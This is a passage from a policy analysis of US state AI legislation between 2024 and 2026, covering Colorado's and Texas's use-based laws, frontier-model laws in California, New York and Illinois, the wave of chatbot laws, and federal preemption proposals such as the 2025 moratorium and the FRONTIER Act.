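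The spread of Colorado's design in late 2024 and early 2025 looks like imitation. Legislators in other states could not have learned from its results, because its duties were not due to begin until February 2026, more than a year after the Texas draft appeared. The matching text also suggests imitation.

If legislators in four states were drawing on shared drafts through the working group, the Texas and Colorado bills may have come out of the same meetings, rather than Texas following Colorado. Colorado's success would still have helped, since sponsors elsewhere could point to an enacted law rather than a proposal. But some version of the Texas bill would probably have existed even if Polis had vetoed Colorado's.

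Learning and competition explain more of what happened next.

### The retreat

Virginia came closest to joining Colorado. In February 2025 its legislature narrowly passed Maldonado's new bill, HB 2094, which covered the same kinds of decisions as Colorado's law, but only where AI was the principal basis for them. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it on March 24. He argued that it would discourage investment and new jobs, and would burden small firms without large legal departments the most. He also argued that existing law already dealt with discrimination. His concern about investment and jobs is what we would expect if states compete for business.

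In Texas, Capriglione himself replaced HB 1709 in March 2025 with a much shorter bill, HB 149, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June. The new law keeps the name TRAIGA but drops the duty of reasonable care and the impact assessments for private businesses. It prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and provides that disparate impact alone does not prove intent. It keeps the AI council as an advisory body that cannot make binding rules.

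The change matters a great deal for someone like the rejected applicant in Denver. Suppose a Texas company's hiring software rejects women more often than men because it learned from the company's past hires. Under HB 1709, the company could have been liable for failing to take reasonable care. Under HB 149, it is liable only if someone intended the software to discriminate, which will rarely be true and is hard to prove. A critic of HB 1709 would say Texas fixed a bill that covered too much, while a civil-rights advocate would say HB 149 fails to cover most discrimination by software.

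Colorado took longer to scale back its law. Polis had signed the 2024 act with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. They failed to agree on a revision in their regular 2025 session, and a special session in August only postponed the act from February 1 to June 30, 2026. xAI then sued to stop the act. A federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on April 27, 2026, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that the attorney general, Phil Weiser, confirmed he would not enforce the 2024 act that summer while its replacement was pending.

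The replacement, SB 26-189, became law within two weeks. Rodriguez, who had also sponsored the 2024 act, introduced it with the Senate president on May 1, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on May 14. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* describes broad bipartisan support after two years of attempts to revise the earlier act.

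The new act removes the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programs and the impact assessments, but keeps notice, explanation, correction and human review. It no longer covers decisions about legal services. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), it gives health providers, insurers, lenders and schools accommodations that the old act lacked or left underdeveloped. The firm also points to a new rule that stops a software vendor and its customer from using a contract to shift the cost of their own discrimination onto each other, which indirectly benefits people with discrimination claims.

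Enforcement may be light. The Colorado General Assembly gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need less than half of one full-time employee.

Ball had proposed that bills of this type exempt general-purpose models completely and define discrimination by intent. Texas adopted the intent-based definition. Colorado partly adopted the exemption, applying it conditionally to general-purpose chatbots.

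Even the narrower Colorado act remains contested. The attorney general published a revised draft of the rules on October 6, 2026, and held a hearing on October 26. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, argues that businesses need at least 12 months after the final rules to prepare. The attorney general had offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but Crenshaw objected that such a statement is not binding. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports similar complaints from technology and banking groups. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

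On November 20, despite xAI's lawsuit, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave January 1, 2027, as the new act's starting date.

### Did the veto speed up the spread?

The main events in order are:

| Date | Event | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| May 17, 2024 | Colorado enacts SB 24-205 | Uses |
| September 29, 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | Frontier |
| October 2024 | Capriglione circulates the TRAIGA draft in Texas | Uses |
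| December 2024 | Capriglione files HB 1709 | Uses |
| March 2025 | Capriglione introduces HB 149; Youngkin vetoes Virginia's HB 2094 | Uses |
| June 2025 | Texas enacts HB 149; California's expert group reports | Uses; frontier |
| August 2025 | Colorado postpones SB 24-205 | Uses |
| September 29, 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | Frontier |
| April 27, 2026 | A federal court blocks enforcement of SB 24-205 | Uses |
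| May 14, 2026 | Colorado enacts SB 26-189 | Uses |
| January 1, 2027 | SB 26-189 is due to take effect | Uses |

Colorado acted before the veto, so the veto cannot have created the template, but it might have helped the template spread. Ball counted four states with bills of this type when he wrote about the Texas draft that autumn, and nearly 20 by early 2025. The veto came between the two counts. Its language could have helped sponsors, because Newsom faulted SB 1047 for ignoring high-risk settings and critical decisions, which Colorado's act regulates. Ball also noticed people responding to the veto by suggesting that states regulate uses of AI instead of models.

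The legislative calendar explains the increase at least as well. Most state legislatures begin their sessions in January, and 2025 brought the first regular sessions after Colorado enacted its law. Texas's legislature meets only in odd-numbered years, so January 2025 was Capriglione's first chance to file a similar bill after Polis signed Colorado's. Sponsors in Virginia and Connecticut had tried to pass such bills before the veto and were trying again. The Texas draft was long, contained text from Colorado's law, and appeared within about a month of the veto, so work on it probably began before Newsom made his decision.

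The vacuum argument would have direct support if one of the sponsors had dropped a frontier bill after the veto and taken up Colorado's design, or had told colleagues that California's failure made a broad law necessary. No such case has come to light. Legislators in New York, Illinois and Michigan instead considered frontier bills in 2025, so the veto did not remove frontier rules from other states' agendas. On this record, the veto at most slightly helped broad bills that were coming anyway.

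The fate of those bills is harder to explain with the vacuum argument. Virginia, Texas and Connecticut all considered the Colorado design in 2025, but none enacted it. Colorado then abandoned the most demanding parts. None of these four states had a frontier law that could have satisfied the demand for action. Business opposition, two skeptical governors, Colorado's difficulties and a lawsuit were enough to hold back broad rules.

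This also weakens the shield argument, at least for businesses deciding what a frontier law is worth to them. By the trade association's calculation, backing a frontier law is worthwhile only if it greatly reduces the chance of a broad one. People who warned in 2024 that broad rules were coming correctly predicted that legislators would propose them, but seem to have overestimated the chance that such rules would pass and survive.

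### California tries again

If the veto led to broader AI regulation anywhere, it should have done so in California, where the same legislators, advocates and unions had just lost a fight. In 2025, the legislator behind AB 2930 introduced another broad bill on automated decisions, AB 1018, but it stalled that September. California's privacy agency also adopted rules on automated decisions that take effect on January 1, 2027, but it was already working on them before the veto, under a privacy law voters approved in 2020.

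The veto of SB 1047, a narrow bill, led to an even narrower law. Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which also regulates frontier models. The California State Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as narrower than SB 1047 and as an attempt to carry out the recommendations of the expert group, which had delivered its final report in June 2025. SB 53 does not forbid the release of a risky model, and it does not require a shutdown capability or an outside audit.

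Companies that opposed SB 1047 therefore benefited from the veto, at least for a time. They avoided the bill's liability and audits, and the broad law that Hammond and Mowshowitz had predicted did not arrive in the following year. Their advantage has since shrunk, because Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028 and California enacted several laws on AI at work in 2026. Those workplace laws are the best remaining evidence that the vacuum left by the veto eventually led to broader regulation. But they came after California had passed its frontier law, SB 53, which should have at least partly filled the vacuum, and the unions behind them had been seeking such rules since before SB 53 existed.

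Newsom's veto was also a weak test of whether blocking a narrow law leads its supporters to seek broader regulation. He told them that he agreed with their aims, appointed experts to work on those aims and invited another bill. Safety advocates who expected a second chance within months had little reason to join a broader coalition. They might have joined one if he had ruled out frontier laws altogether.

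## Did rules on uses slow down where frontier laws passed?

California and New York have each held a legislative session since their governors signed frontier laws in late 2025, so the 2026 sessions offer a test of whether those laws held back rules on AI uses. Neither state enacted a broad law like Colorado's, but similar states without a frontier law didn't either, and legislators had begun to abandon that approach before Newsom signed SB 53, California's frontier law. Narrower rules on chatbots, workplaces and health care continued to appear, especially in California.

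### Counting the laws

The main trackers of state AI laws count different things, so their totals can't be combined. MultiState, which monitors legislation for clients, counts almost anything related to AI, even a bill that only sets up a study group. Its *2025 State of State AI Policy* lists 99 laws passed out of 634 bills in 2024, and 144 out of 1,208 in 2025. The number of laws rose by 45 percent, while the share of bills that passed fell from about 16 percent to 12 percent.

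Most of the 144 laws from 2025 did not regulate how businesses build or use AI. Sixty-seven dealt with deepfakes, 22 bound only public agencies, and 27 contained no mandate. The other 28, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act, put specific duties on private developers or deployers.

New York University's Center on Technology Policy keeps a separate count, which leaves out laws on data centers. Its director, Brennen (2026), reports 109 AI laws by July 1, 2026, in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*. That is 10 percent fewer than the 121 the center had counted by the same date in 2025. Its count for all of 2025 was 159. Comparing the 109 with MultiState's 144 would give a fall of 24 percent, but the two organizations count laws differently.

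The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) counts 210 bills in 2025 that could affect private companies' AI, excluding subjects such as elections and criminal law. By October, governors had signed 11 that directly affected the private sector and had nine more to decide on.

In the table, "No count" means none of the three trackers gives a total for that type of law and year. The two health care figures come from different trackers and cover different things, so they don't show a trend.

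| Type of law | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad rules on high-risk decisions | Colorado's act | No new standalone act | Colorado replaced its act with a narrower one |
| Companion chatbots | No count | 2 states | 14 states by July 1 |
| Health care | No count | 4 laws (Gluck and colleagues) | At least 6 on health insurers alone by July 1 (Brennen) |
| Employment | No count | No count | No count, but at least 4 in California |
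| Pricing | No count | No count, but New York required disclosure | No count, but Connecticut and Nebraska set limits |
| Frontier models | None | California and New York | Illinois |

Broad rules on AI uses were already failing in 2025, mostly before Newsom signed SB 53. About 11 percent of the bills that Gluck and her colleagues tracked that year concerned high-risk or automated decisions. Nineteen of those never got past introduction, and none created a new standalone law. To get other bills passed, sponsors removed impact assessments and similar duties.

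SB 53 can't explain the dip in the first half of 2026 either. California had enacted no AI laws by July 1, because its governor decides on most bills in September and October. Fewer other states had passed AI laws by July 1, 29 compared with 39 a year earlier, but those that did passed more each, an average of 3.8 instead of 3.1.

### California after SB 53

California's legislature considered 48 AI bills in 2025, according to MultiState. Newsom signed nine, including the frontier law, SB 53, and vetoed three. MultiState counted 18 signed in 2024, so the number of AI bills signed halved in the year SB 53 passed.

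Newsom's vetoes explain only a third of that drop, which a defender of the shield argument could cite as evidence. If he had signed the three bills he vetoed, the total would have been 12, still well below 18. The rest of the drop came from the legislature passing fewer bills, and it finished its work before he signed SB 53. Legislators might have passed fewer other bills because they expected SB 53 to become law. Manatt's *California Privacy and AI Roundup 2025* offers the simpler explanation that legislators had learned from the failure of ambitious bills in 2024.

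Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers selected bills in five states, lists the three vetoed bills as AB 1064, SB 7 and SB 11. Within a year of the vetoes, Newsom had signed a law on the subject of each.

| Subject | What Newsom vetoed in 2025 | What he signed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Children's use of companion chatbots | AB 1064, a ban unless the chatbot was not foreseeably capable of certain harms | SB 1119, with risk assessments, outside audits, age checks and default time limits |
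| Automated decisions about workers | SB 7, with advance notice to workers | SB 947, with human review of firing and discipline, and notice afterwards |
| Digital replicas of real people | SB 11, which also required warnings from makers of replica tools | Changes to the state's likeness and impersonation laws to cover AI deepfakes |

SB 1119 drops AB 1064's near-ban but is still demanding. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes it as the only American law that requires companion chatbot companies to assess risks to children and undergo independent child-safety audits. A child who suffers actual harm from a violation can also sue, or a parent can sue for the child. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), no other AI or privacy bill of the session created such a right. SB 53,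 the frontier law, gives the public no right to sue, so chatbot companies ended 2026 with more legal exposure under a use-based law than frontier developers have under SB 53.

The governor signed three more workplace laws on September 30, 2026:

- AB 1883 bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to read workers' emotions or collect neural data, unless the purpose is safety.
- AB 1331 restricts surveillance tools in workplace bathrooms, whether or not they use AI.
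- SB 951 requires employers to disclose when AI or other automation is a substantial cause of a mass layoff.

Two health care laws also passed. AB 1979 bars clinics and hospitals from letting AI independently perform tasks that the law reserves for licensed staff. SB 503 requires reasonable efforts to find and reduce bias in software that helps clinicians make decisions. Another law, SB 574, governs how lawyers use generative AI.

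Johnson reported that Newsom also vetoed two bills that unions wanted for health workers. The legislature sent him bills on chatbots in customer service (AB 1609), toys (SB 867) and psychotherapy (SB 903), and on clinicians who override software (AB 2575). Even if he vetoed all four, rules on uses did not slow down in California in the year after SB 53. There might have been more such rules without SB 53, but the list already covers most of what the unions asked for.

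### New York's Senate and Assembly

Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The following June, New York's Senate sent the Assembly S 1169, a Colorado-style bill against algorithmic discrimination, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) by Engine, an advocacy group for startups. The bill would have required independent audits of high-risk systems. It would also have let individuals sue, whereas Colorado's 2024 act left enforcement to the attorney general.

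The Assembly did not pass S 1169. By August 3, Steptoe had listed it as failed, along with a second Colorado-style bill and separate bills on automated lending, tenant screening and hiring.

Six months after the governor signed a frontier law, the Senate passed one of the broadest use-based bills in the country, but the Assembly did not act. The Assembly's inaction fits the view that frontier laws hold back broad rules, while the Senate's vote counts against it. Both chambers had passed the RAISE Act, so if it had satisfied legislators' wish to act on AI, the effect should have appeared in both. Colorado-style bills also failed in states with no frontier law, so the RAISE Act isn't needed to explain the Assembly's inaction.

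Narrower bills did better. By August 3 both houses had passed a ban on chatbot features that are unsafe for minors, a ban on chatbot toys, and a requirement that larger employers report each year on how AI affects their hiring. The bills still needed Governor Hochul's approval.

In the same session, two attempts to strengthen the frontier law failed. One would have required large developers to hire an outside verifier every year, and the other would have set minimum standards for their safety frameworks. New York's legislators were more willing to regulate particular uses than to add duties under the RAISE Act.

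### Illinois passed a frontier law and little else

Illinois looks like the best case for the shield argument. Its legislature passed SB 315 in the spring of 2026. In the same session, it passed none of the chatbot, pricing or employment bills on Steptoe's list, which includes at least five on chatbots, two on personalized pricing and three on work.

Most AI bills fail everywhere, though. MultiState's figures for 2025 imply that a typical bill had about a 12 percent chance of becoming law. If each of the ten Illinois bills had that chance, and their fates were independent, all ten would fail about 28 percent of the time. But several of the bills overlapped, and the same committees probably handled them, which makes it even more likely that all ten would fail.

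Industry support also helps explain why SB 315 passed. According to Engine, OpenAI had opposed similar bills but endorsed this one, calling it a form of "reverse federalism" in which a few large states set a standard that the whole market follows. A bill backed by one of the biggest companies it regulates has an advantage over one that alarms employers across the state.

If SB 315 did crowd out the other bills, the ones that failed included a well-targeted bill as well as a sweeping one. The sweeping bill, HB 4980, would have completely barred public employers from using automated systems for purposes such as hiring and performance reviews. The more modest SB 3384 would have required AI companions to have a plan for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind people that they were not talking to a human. A business group might welcome the loss of HB 4980, but the loss of SB 3384 is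 the kind of result that worries people who make the diversion argument.

Illinois provides limited evidence because the other bills failed before SB 315 became law. The state had also restricted AI in therapy the year before, which may have reduced demand for one kind of chatbot bill.

### Connecticut's SB 5

Connecticut is the closest example of a legislature replacing a Colorado-style bill with a frontier law. Senator Maroney's broad bill failed in 2024. In 2025 the state Senate passed a version that kept mainly transparency duties, but it did not become law either. In 2026 the legislature enacted SB 5, which has rules on chatbots and youth safety, a program for testing AI products under relaxed requirements, and provisions on frontier developers.

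Engine describes Connecticut's SB 5 as regulating frontier model developers, but Brennen found that it took only one part of the California and New York laws, protection for whistleblowers at those companies. It does not require the companies to assess risks, report incidents or hire auditors. Connecticut therefore hardly has a frontier law, so such a law can't explain why a hospital or an employer there escaped the broad bill.

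The chatbot and youth provisions are rules on uses, so most of what replaced the broad bill was narrower regulation of the same general kind. Part of the broad approach had also survived in Connecticut's privacy law. Gluck and colleagues report that the state amended that law in 2025, through SB 1295, to cover automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. When SB 5 passed, Connecticut therefore already had some protection for people turned down by software.

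### Similar states without a frontier law

Massachusetts is a useful comparison for Illinois and New York because it is also a Democratic state with an active legislature, but it had no frontier law. Its Colorado-style bill, H 97, failed in 2026, as did its bills on automated hiring and two separate chatbot bills. Both chambers passed versions of an economic development bill containing a frontier act and a rule that businesses must disclose their chatbots, but they had not agreed on a final text by early August.

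| State | Frontier law | Broad rules on AI decisions in 2026 | Narrower rules on uses in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | September 2025 | None enacted | Several on chatbots, work and health care |
| New York | December 2025 | Passed the Senate, failed in the Assembly | Bills on chatbots, toys and hiring reports passed both houses |
| Illinois | July 2026 | None enacted | Chatbot, pricing and employment bills failed |
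| Connecticut | Whistleblower protection only | Earlier broad bill dropped | Chatbot, youth-safety and pricing rules |
| Massachusetts | None | Failed | Chatbot disclosure passed as part of a larger bill, not yet final |
| Virginia | None | None enacted | Chatbot and credit bills failed |
| Colorado | None | Replaced with a narrower act | Laws on AI in therapy and health insurance |

The entries in the third column are almost all the same. California, which has a frontier law, and Virginia, which doesn't, both ended the year without a broad law on AI decisions. Colorado's new act comes closest to one. As in 2025, broad rules failed in states with and without a frontier law, which fits the independence view better than the shield argument.

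Narrow rules on particular uses vary more between states, but not in the direction the shield argument predicts. California and New York, the only two states with a full session after their frontier laws, moved more of these bills through both houses than Massachusetts or Virginia did. Colorado, which has no frontier law, took the same path as California, giving up its broad duties and passing laws on particular uses instead. HB 1195 restricts AI in mental health therapy. HB 1139 prevents insurers from denying coverage solely because of AI-generated group data and requires a qualified person to make the final decision on a recommended denial.

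### Why legislators turned to chatbots

Chatbots drew the most legislative activity in the 2026 sessions. By Brennen's count, legislators introduced more than 100 bills on companion chatbots, and 14 states had enacted one by July 1. Democrats fully controlled six of those states and Republicans eight.

None of the three states with frontier laws seems to have been among the 14. California had enacted no AI laws by then, the Illinois bills had failed, and New York's were waiting for the governor's decision. So legislators in the 14 states were apparently not persuaded by a frontier law of their own.

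Events and earlier chatbot laws explain the wave better. Manatt describes several of California's 2025 laws as responses to headlines about AI companions. SB 1119 is known as Adam's Law, apparently after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian whose parents sued OpenAI in 2025 over his suicide. Brennen found that most of the 2026 laws build on chatbot laws that California and New York passed in 2025. They typically require a chatbot to disclose that it isn't human, and require its operator to deal with self-harm and with sexual content involving minors.

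California's own law followed the same path. When Newsom vetoed AB 1064 on October 13, 2025, he promised to build on the milder SB 243, DLA Piper (2025) reported. Nine days later, the vetoed bill's backers submitted a ballot initiative that reused much of its text, including its ban on dangerous chatbots for children, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. SB 1119 then amended SB 243. Legislators who opposed a strict chatbot law had reason to fear that voters would pass a stricter one, and SB 53 did not help them counter that threat.

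The evidence about motives comes from the names of bills, the laws they amend and the order of events, so it is weaker than testimony from the sponsors would be. A sponsor might have cited a teenager's death in public while privately reasoning that SB 53 had shown AI laws to be politically safe. But that would not explain why so many Republican states, which had shown little interest in copying SB 53, passed chatbot laws at the same time.

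Chatbot legislation also complicates the claim that states have moved from broad rules to well-targeted ones. Engine objects that "chatbot" can cover tutors, translators and customer service tools as well as AI companions. It specifically criticizes Georgia's SB 540 for covering chatbots embedded in other products, with no exemption. A startup that sells a language tutor could face age checks and disclosure rules that legislators wrote for a very different product. Parents' groups might answer that children also confide in tutors. Either way, the absence of Colorado-style laws doesn't mean that legislators have stopped writing broad definitions.

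### Frontier laws as cover or precedent

Newsom's objections to AB 1064 and SB 7 did not rely on SB 53, even if that law made it politically easier for him to reject other bills. In 2026 he vetoed a ban on selling sensitive personal data, calling the "categorical ban" a "step too far", according to Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*. He usually objected that a bill covered too much, and he could have said that just as easily without a frontier law.

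By September 2026 California's governor was using the idea of AI safety to promote rules on uses. He announced the workplace and health laws as further steps to "cement California's AI safety framework". This was political framing, and unions would have wanted the laws under any label. But it is the opposite of what the cover mechanism predicts, because a governor who thought SB 53 had dealt with AI would have little reason to advertise a dozen more laws as part of the same project.

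Some legislators treated SB 53 as a precedent to build on. *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes frontier bills in Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah that added duties to protect children, such as publishing a child-protection plan. Such bills extend the frontier template from catastrophes to an everyday harm, much as the drift argument predicts, but the extension happens when another state copies the law.

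Those bills made little progress. By July, Brennen considered Illinois the only state about to enact a frontier law in 2026. Illinois legislators passed SB 315, which addressed only catastrophic risk, rather than SB 3261, which combined frontier duties with child protection and also covered large chatbot providers. So far, legislatures that wanted both kinds of rule have mostly written separate laws.

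### How much a handful of states can show

Much besides frontier laws changed between 2025 and 2026. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge some state AI laws, but the order spared state rules on child safety and data centers. Legislators then passed many laws on both subjects. Brennen thinks the order may have led fewer states to act and influenced what they passed, although both subjects would have attracted attention anyway. If he is right, federal pressure could explain much of the shift from broad rules to chatbot rules.

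Legislative calendars also distort comparisons between years. Some states, including Texas, hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so 2026 was likely to produce fewer laws whatever legislators thought of AI. Of the 44 states in the second year of a two-year session, 23 let bills carry over from 2025 and 21 required sponsors to reintroduce them, according to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*. A bill that seems to have been revived in response to a frontier law may have carried over from 2025.

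The states with frontier laws are also unusually active on AI in general. MultiState counts 38 major AI actions in California over the past few years, 16 in Texas, 15 each in Illinois and New York, and 14 in Utah. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), from a technology trade association, also lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts and New York among the most active states in 2026. This high level of general activity could hide a modest shield effect in the table.

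One of Brennen's comparisons shows how much the results can depend on a single state. The president's order threatened some states' federal broadband money. States that had enacted AI laws in 2026 by July 1 had an average of $742 million of that money, compared with $921 million for the others, as would be expected if states with more to lose had held back. Moving only California into the first group reverses the comparison, raising that group's average to $874 million and lowering the other's to $780 million.

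The evidence on frontier laws has the same problem, with even fewer cases. If these laws had no effect and the five states in Steptoe's tracker differed only by luck, California and New York would still be the two with the fewest new rules on uses one time in ten, because there are ten ways to pick two states out of five. Even that result, the best possible one for the shield argument, would therefore be weak evidence. The actual result was close to the reverse, with those two states passing the most, and it is weak evidence too. It is enough to cast doubt on a large and immediate slowdown. But the trade association needed only a fall of a few percentage points in the chance of a broad law to justify backing a frontier law, and five states are too few to show a change that small.

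In 2027, Illinois will become the third state to hold a legislative session with a frontier law already in place. Its legislators can reintroduce their bills on chatbots, pricing and hiring, as California's did after the 2025 vetoes. If those bills fail again while Massachusetts and other states without a frontier law pass similar ones, that will be stronger evidence for the shield argument than any so far.

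## Would a federal frontier law displace state rules on uses?

A state that passes a frontier law can still regulate AI uses afterward. Congress can take that power away, because a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. A federal frontier law could therefore block state rules on uses, even where unions or parents' groups have the votes to pass them, but only if Congress extends it to uses. In 2025 the House passed a moratorium that covered uses, but the Senate rejected it. The main House proposals of 2026 would leave most state rules on uses in place.

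### Floors, ceilings and conflicts

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, is express when Congress specifies in a statute which state laws it displaces. It is implied when Congress hasn't done so but a court concludes that Congress left no room for state law on the subject, that a company can't obey both laws, or that the state law would frustrate the purpose of the federal one.

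A federal law can set a minimum (a floor) or a maximum (a ceiling). The federal minimum wage is a floor, since states may require employers to pay more. Congress set something closer to a ceiling in 1978, when it barred states from regulating airlines' rates, routes and services. If Congress required frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, Illinois could still demand yearly audits under a floor but not under a ceiling.

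Neither kind of frontier law would displace state rules on hiring software unless its preemption clause covers them or a court finds a conflict. Congress often adds a savings clause listing the state laws it means to leave alone, but a court can still find a conflict despite the clause. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a lawsuit over a missing airbag even though the federal car-safety statute had a clause preserving such lawsuits. The Court held that the suit conflicted with a federal rule that let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint.

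For the trade association imagined earlier, the scope of the clause matters more than anything else in the bill. With no frontier law, the association expected to pay 6, using the invented figures. If a federal frontier law also barred states from regulating uses, the association would pay only 1, the cost of the frontier law itself. If it barred only state frontier laws, a broad state law would be as likely as before, and the association's expected cost would be 7. Developers might still prefer one federal frontier law to several state ones, but retailers and hospitals would gain nothing.

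### The moratorium of 2025

On May 22, 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *House Budget Reconciliation Bill Would Delay State AI Regulation*. The bill would have blocked enforcement of any California frontier law as well as Colorado's 2024 act, since automated decision systems include hiring software.

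People disagreed about how much further the ban went. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (2025) said it covered laws that specifically target AI. A critical analysis published by the Senate Commerce Committee argued that "regulating" also includes lawsuits, and that the ban would therefore have blocked a wrongful-death claim over a medical AI system's mistaken diagnosis. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group that opposed the moratorium, thought it could also reach state laws on data privacy and social media algorithms.

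The moratorium was legally risky because it included no federal rules to replace the state ones. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, cites a Supreme Court ruling that Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it also regulates the private actors there. Supporters could have responded by citing the airline law, which the Court treats as valid because it gives airlines a right to set fares free of state control. No court had to decide the question, because the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the moratorium, which negotiators had by then cut to five years.

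Opposition to preemption was weaker than the vote suggests. The Center for American Progress (2025), which opposed the moratorium, attributed the defeat to how its sponsors had drafted it to fit reconciliation rules, not to near-unanimous dislike of the idea. Reconciliation lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority, but its provisions have to concern federal money. Senator Ted Cruz promised to bring the proposal back.

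### What a president can do without Congress

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025. In it, he told his advisers to recommend a federal law that would preempt state laws in conflict with his AI policy, according to *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* (Mitchell, 2026). He needed legislation because a president cannot preempt state law by order. The Justice Department can sue a state, but it must persuade a judge that the state's law violates the Constitution or an existing federal statute. Federal agencies can override state law by regulation only where Congress has given them the power, and they can withhold grants only within the limits Congress set. The order may have made some legislators more cautious, as Brennen suspected, but it did not displace any state's law.

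The White House published its nonbinding recommendations in March 2026, asking Congress to set national standards in seven areas, including child protection and the preemption of state law. That month Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a draft called the Trump America AI Act. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* describes the draft as limiting state regulation of AI development while keeping some state powers over consumer protection. The House moratorium had not distinguished between developing AI and using it.

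### "Development" in the June draft

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which combined a federal frontier law with a limit on state laws. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish a safety framework and hire a federally licensed auditor every six months. The auditor would judge both whether the framework was adequate and whether the company followed it, which goes further than the audits Illinois will require. Fines could reach $1 million a day.

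In return, no state could "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law "specifically regulating the development of any AI model", according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). The ban would last three years. Because it covers only laws "specifically" regulating development, general laws would still apply, including the anti-discrimination law under which the rejected applicant in Denver could sue. But the ban covers "any AI model", with no compute or revenue threshold. States therefore could not regulate how the startup built its small résumé-scoring program, even though the startup would owe no duties under the federal frontier rules.

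The draft Great American AI Act would leave most state rules on uses in place because of how it defines development. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes the definition, "acts performed or directed by a developer prior to its deployment", and concludes that state laws on companion bots and commercial chatbots would be unaffected. But Insurance Journal (2026) reported that states could not require developers to test models before release.

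Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* is less certain that the line between development and deployment would hold, because many state laws do not separate the two. A rule on how a company offers a chatbot to the public looks safe from preemption. If the rule required the company to retrain or redesign the model before release, a court might treat it as regulating development. Colorado's original 2024 act would have been vulnerable because it required developers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect against discrimination. Its replacement is much less vulnerable because it mostly binds employers and other deployers.

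Trahan's office named some of the state laws that the draft would preempt, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They included AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of a California law on watermarks for AI-generated content. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but the draft treats this the same as preemption.

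### The shorter list in the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks collecting comments and then narrowed the preemption, according to a press release archived by Capitol Releases. They introduced the result, the FRONTIER Act, as H.R. 9925 on July 23. It would not bar state laws on development in general. Under U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three subject areas:

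- disclosure about catastrophic risks;
- outside audits and verification related to those risks;
- reports of safety incidents to government.

The bill expressly leaves states free to regulate deployers and users, protect minors from harm by AI, and set rules for their own agencies' AI. States could also enforce general laws that don't target AI developers. AB 2013 would probably survive this time, because a summary of training data published for copyright or consumer reasons doesn't address catastrophic risk.

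The bill's wording could still lead to lawsuits. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets of the bill. But SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, so California could argue that its duties aren't "new". A developer would answer that the bill stops states from enforcing laws as well as adopting them, and that a ban on enforcement would make little sense if the bill spared every existing law.

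The clause on incident reports is the most likely to displace a state rule on uses. Its heading refers to frontier AI, but its text covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and defines a developer as almost anyone who builds one. For example, a state might require companies that make diagnostic software to report dangerous misdiagnoses to its health department. That rule would be about medicine, but the clause could displace it because the rule would make developers report safety incidents to a state agency. The department could avoid this problem by having hospitals report instead, since the bill preserves rules on deployers.

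The three subject areas also omit the strictest frontier rules. The express ban doesn't seem to cover a limit on research compute, like the one in California's SB 27, or a ban on releasing dangerous models, like the one in SB 1047, because neither is a disclosure, audit or incident-reporting rule. The June draft would have blocked both. Developers would surely argue that federal law preempts such rules by implication, because the FRONTIER Act gives the Secretary of Commerce power to suspend dangerous models. They might win, but they would still have to fight over the state laws they fear most, even though the bill is meant to give them one national standard.

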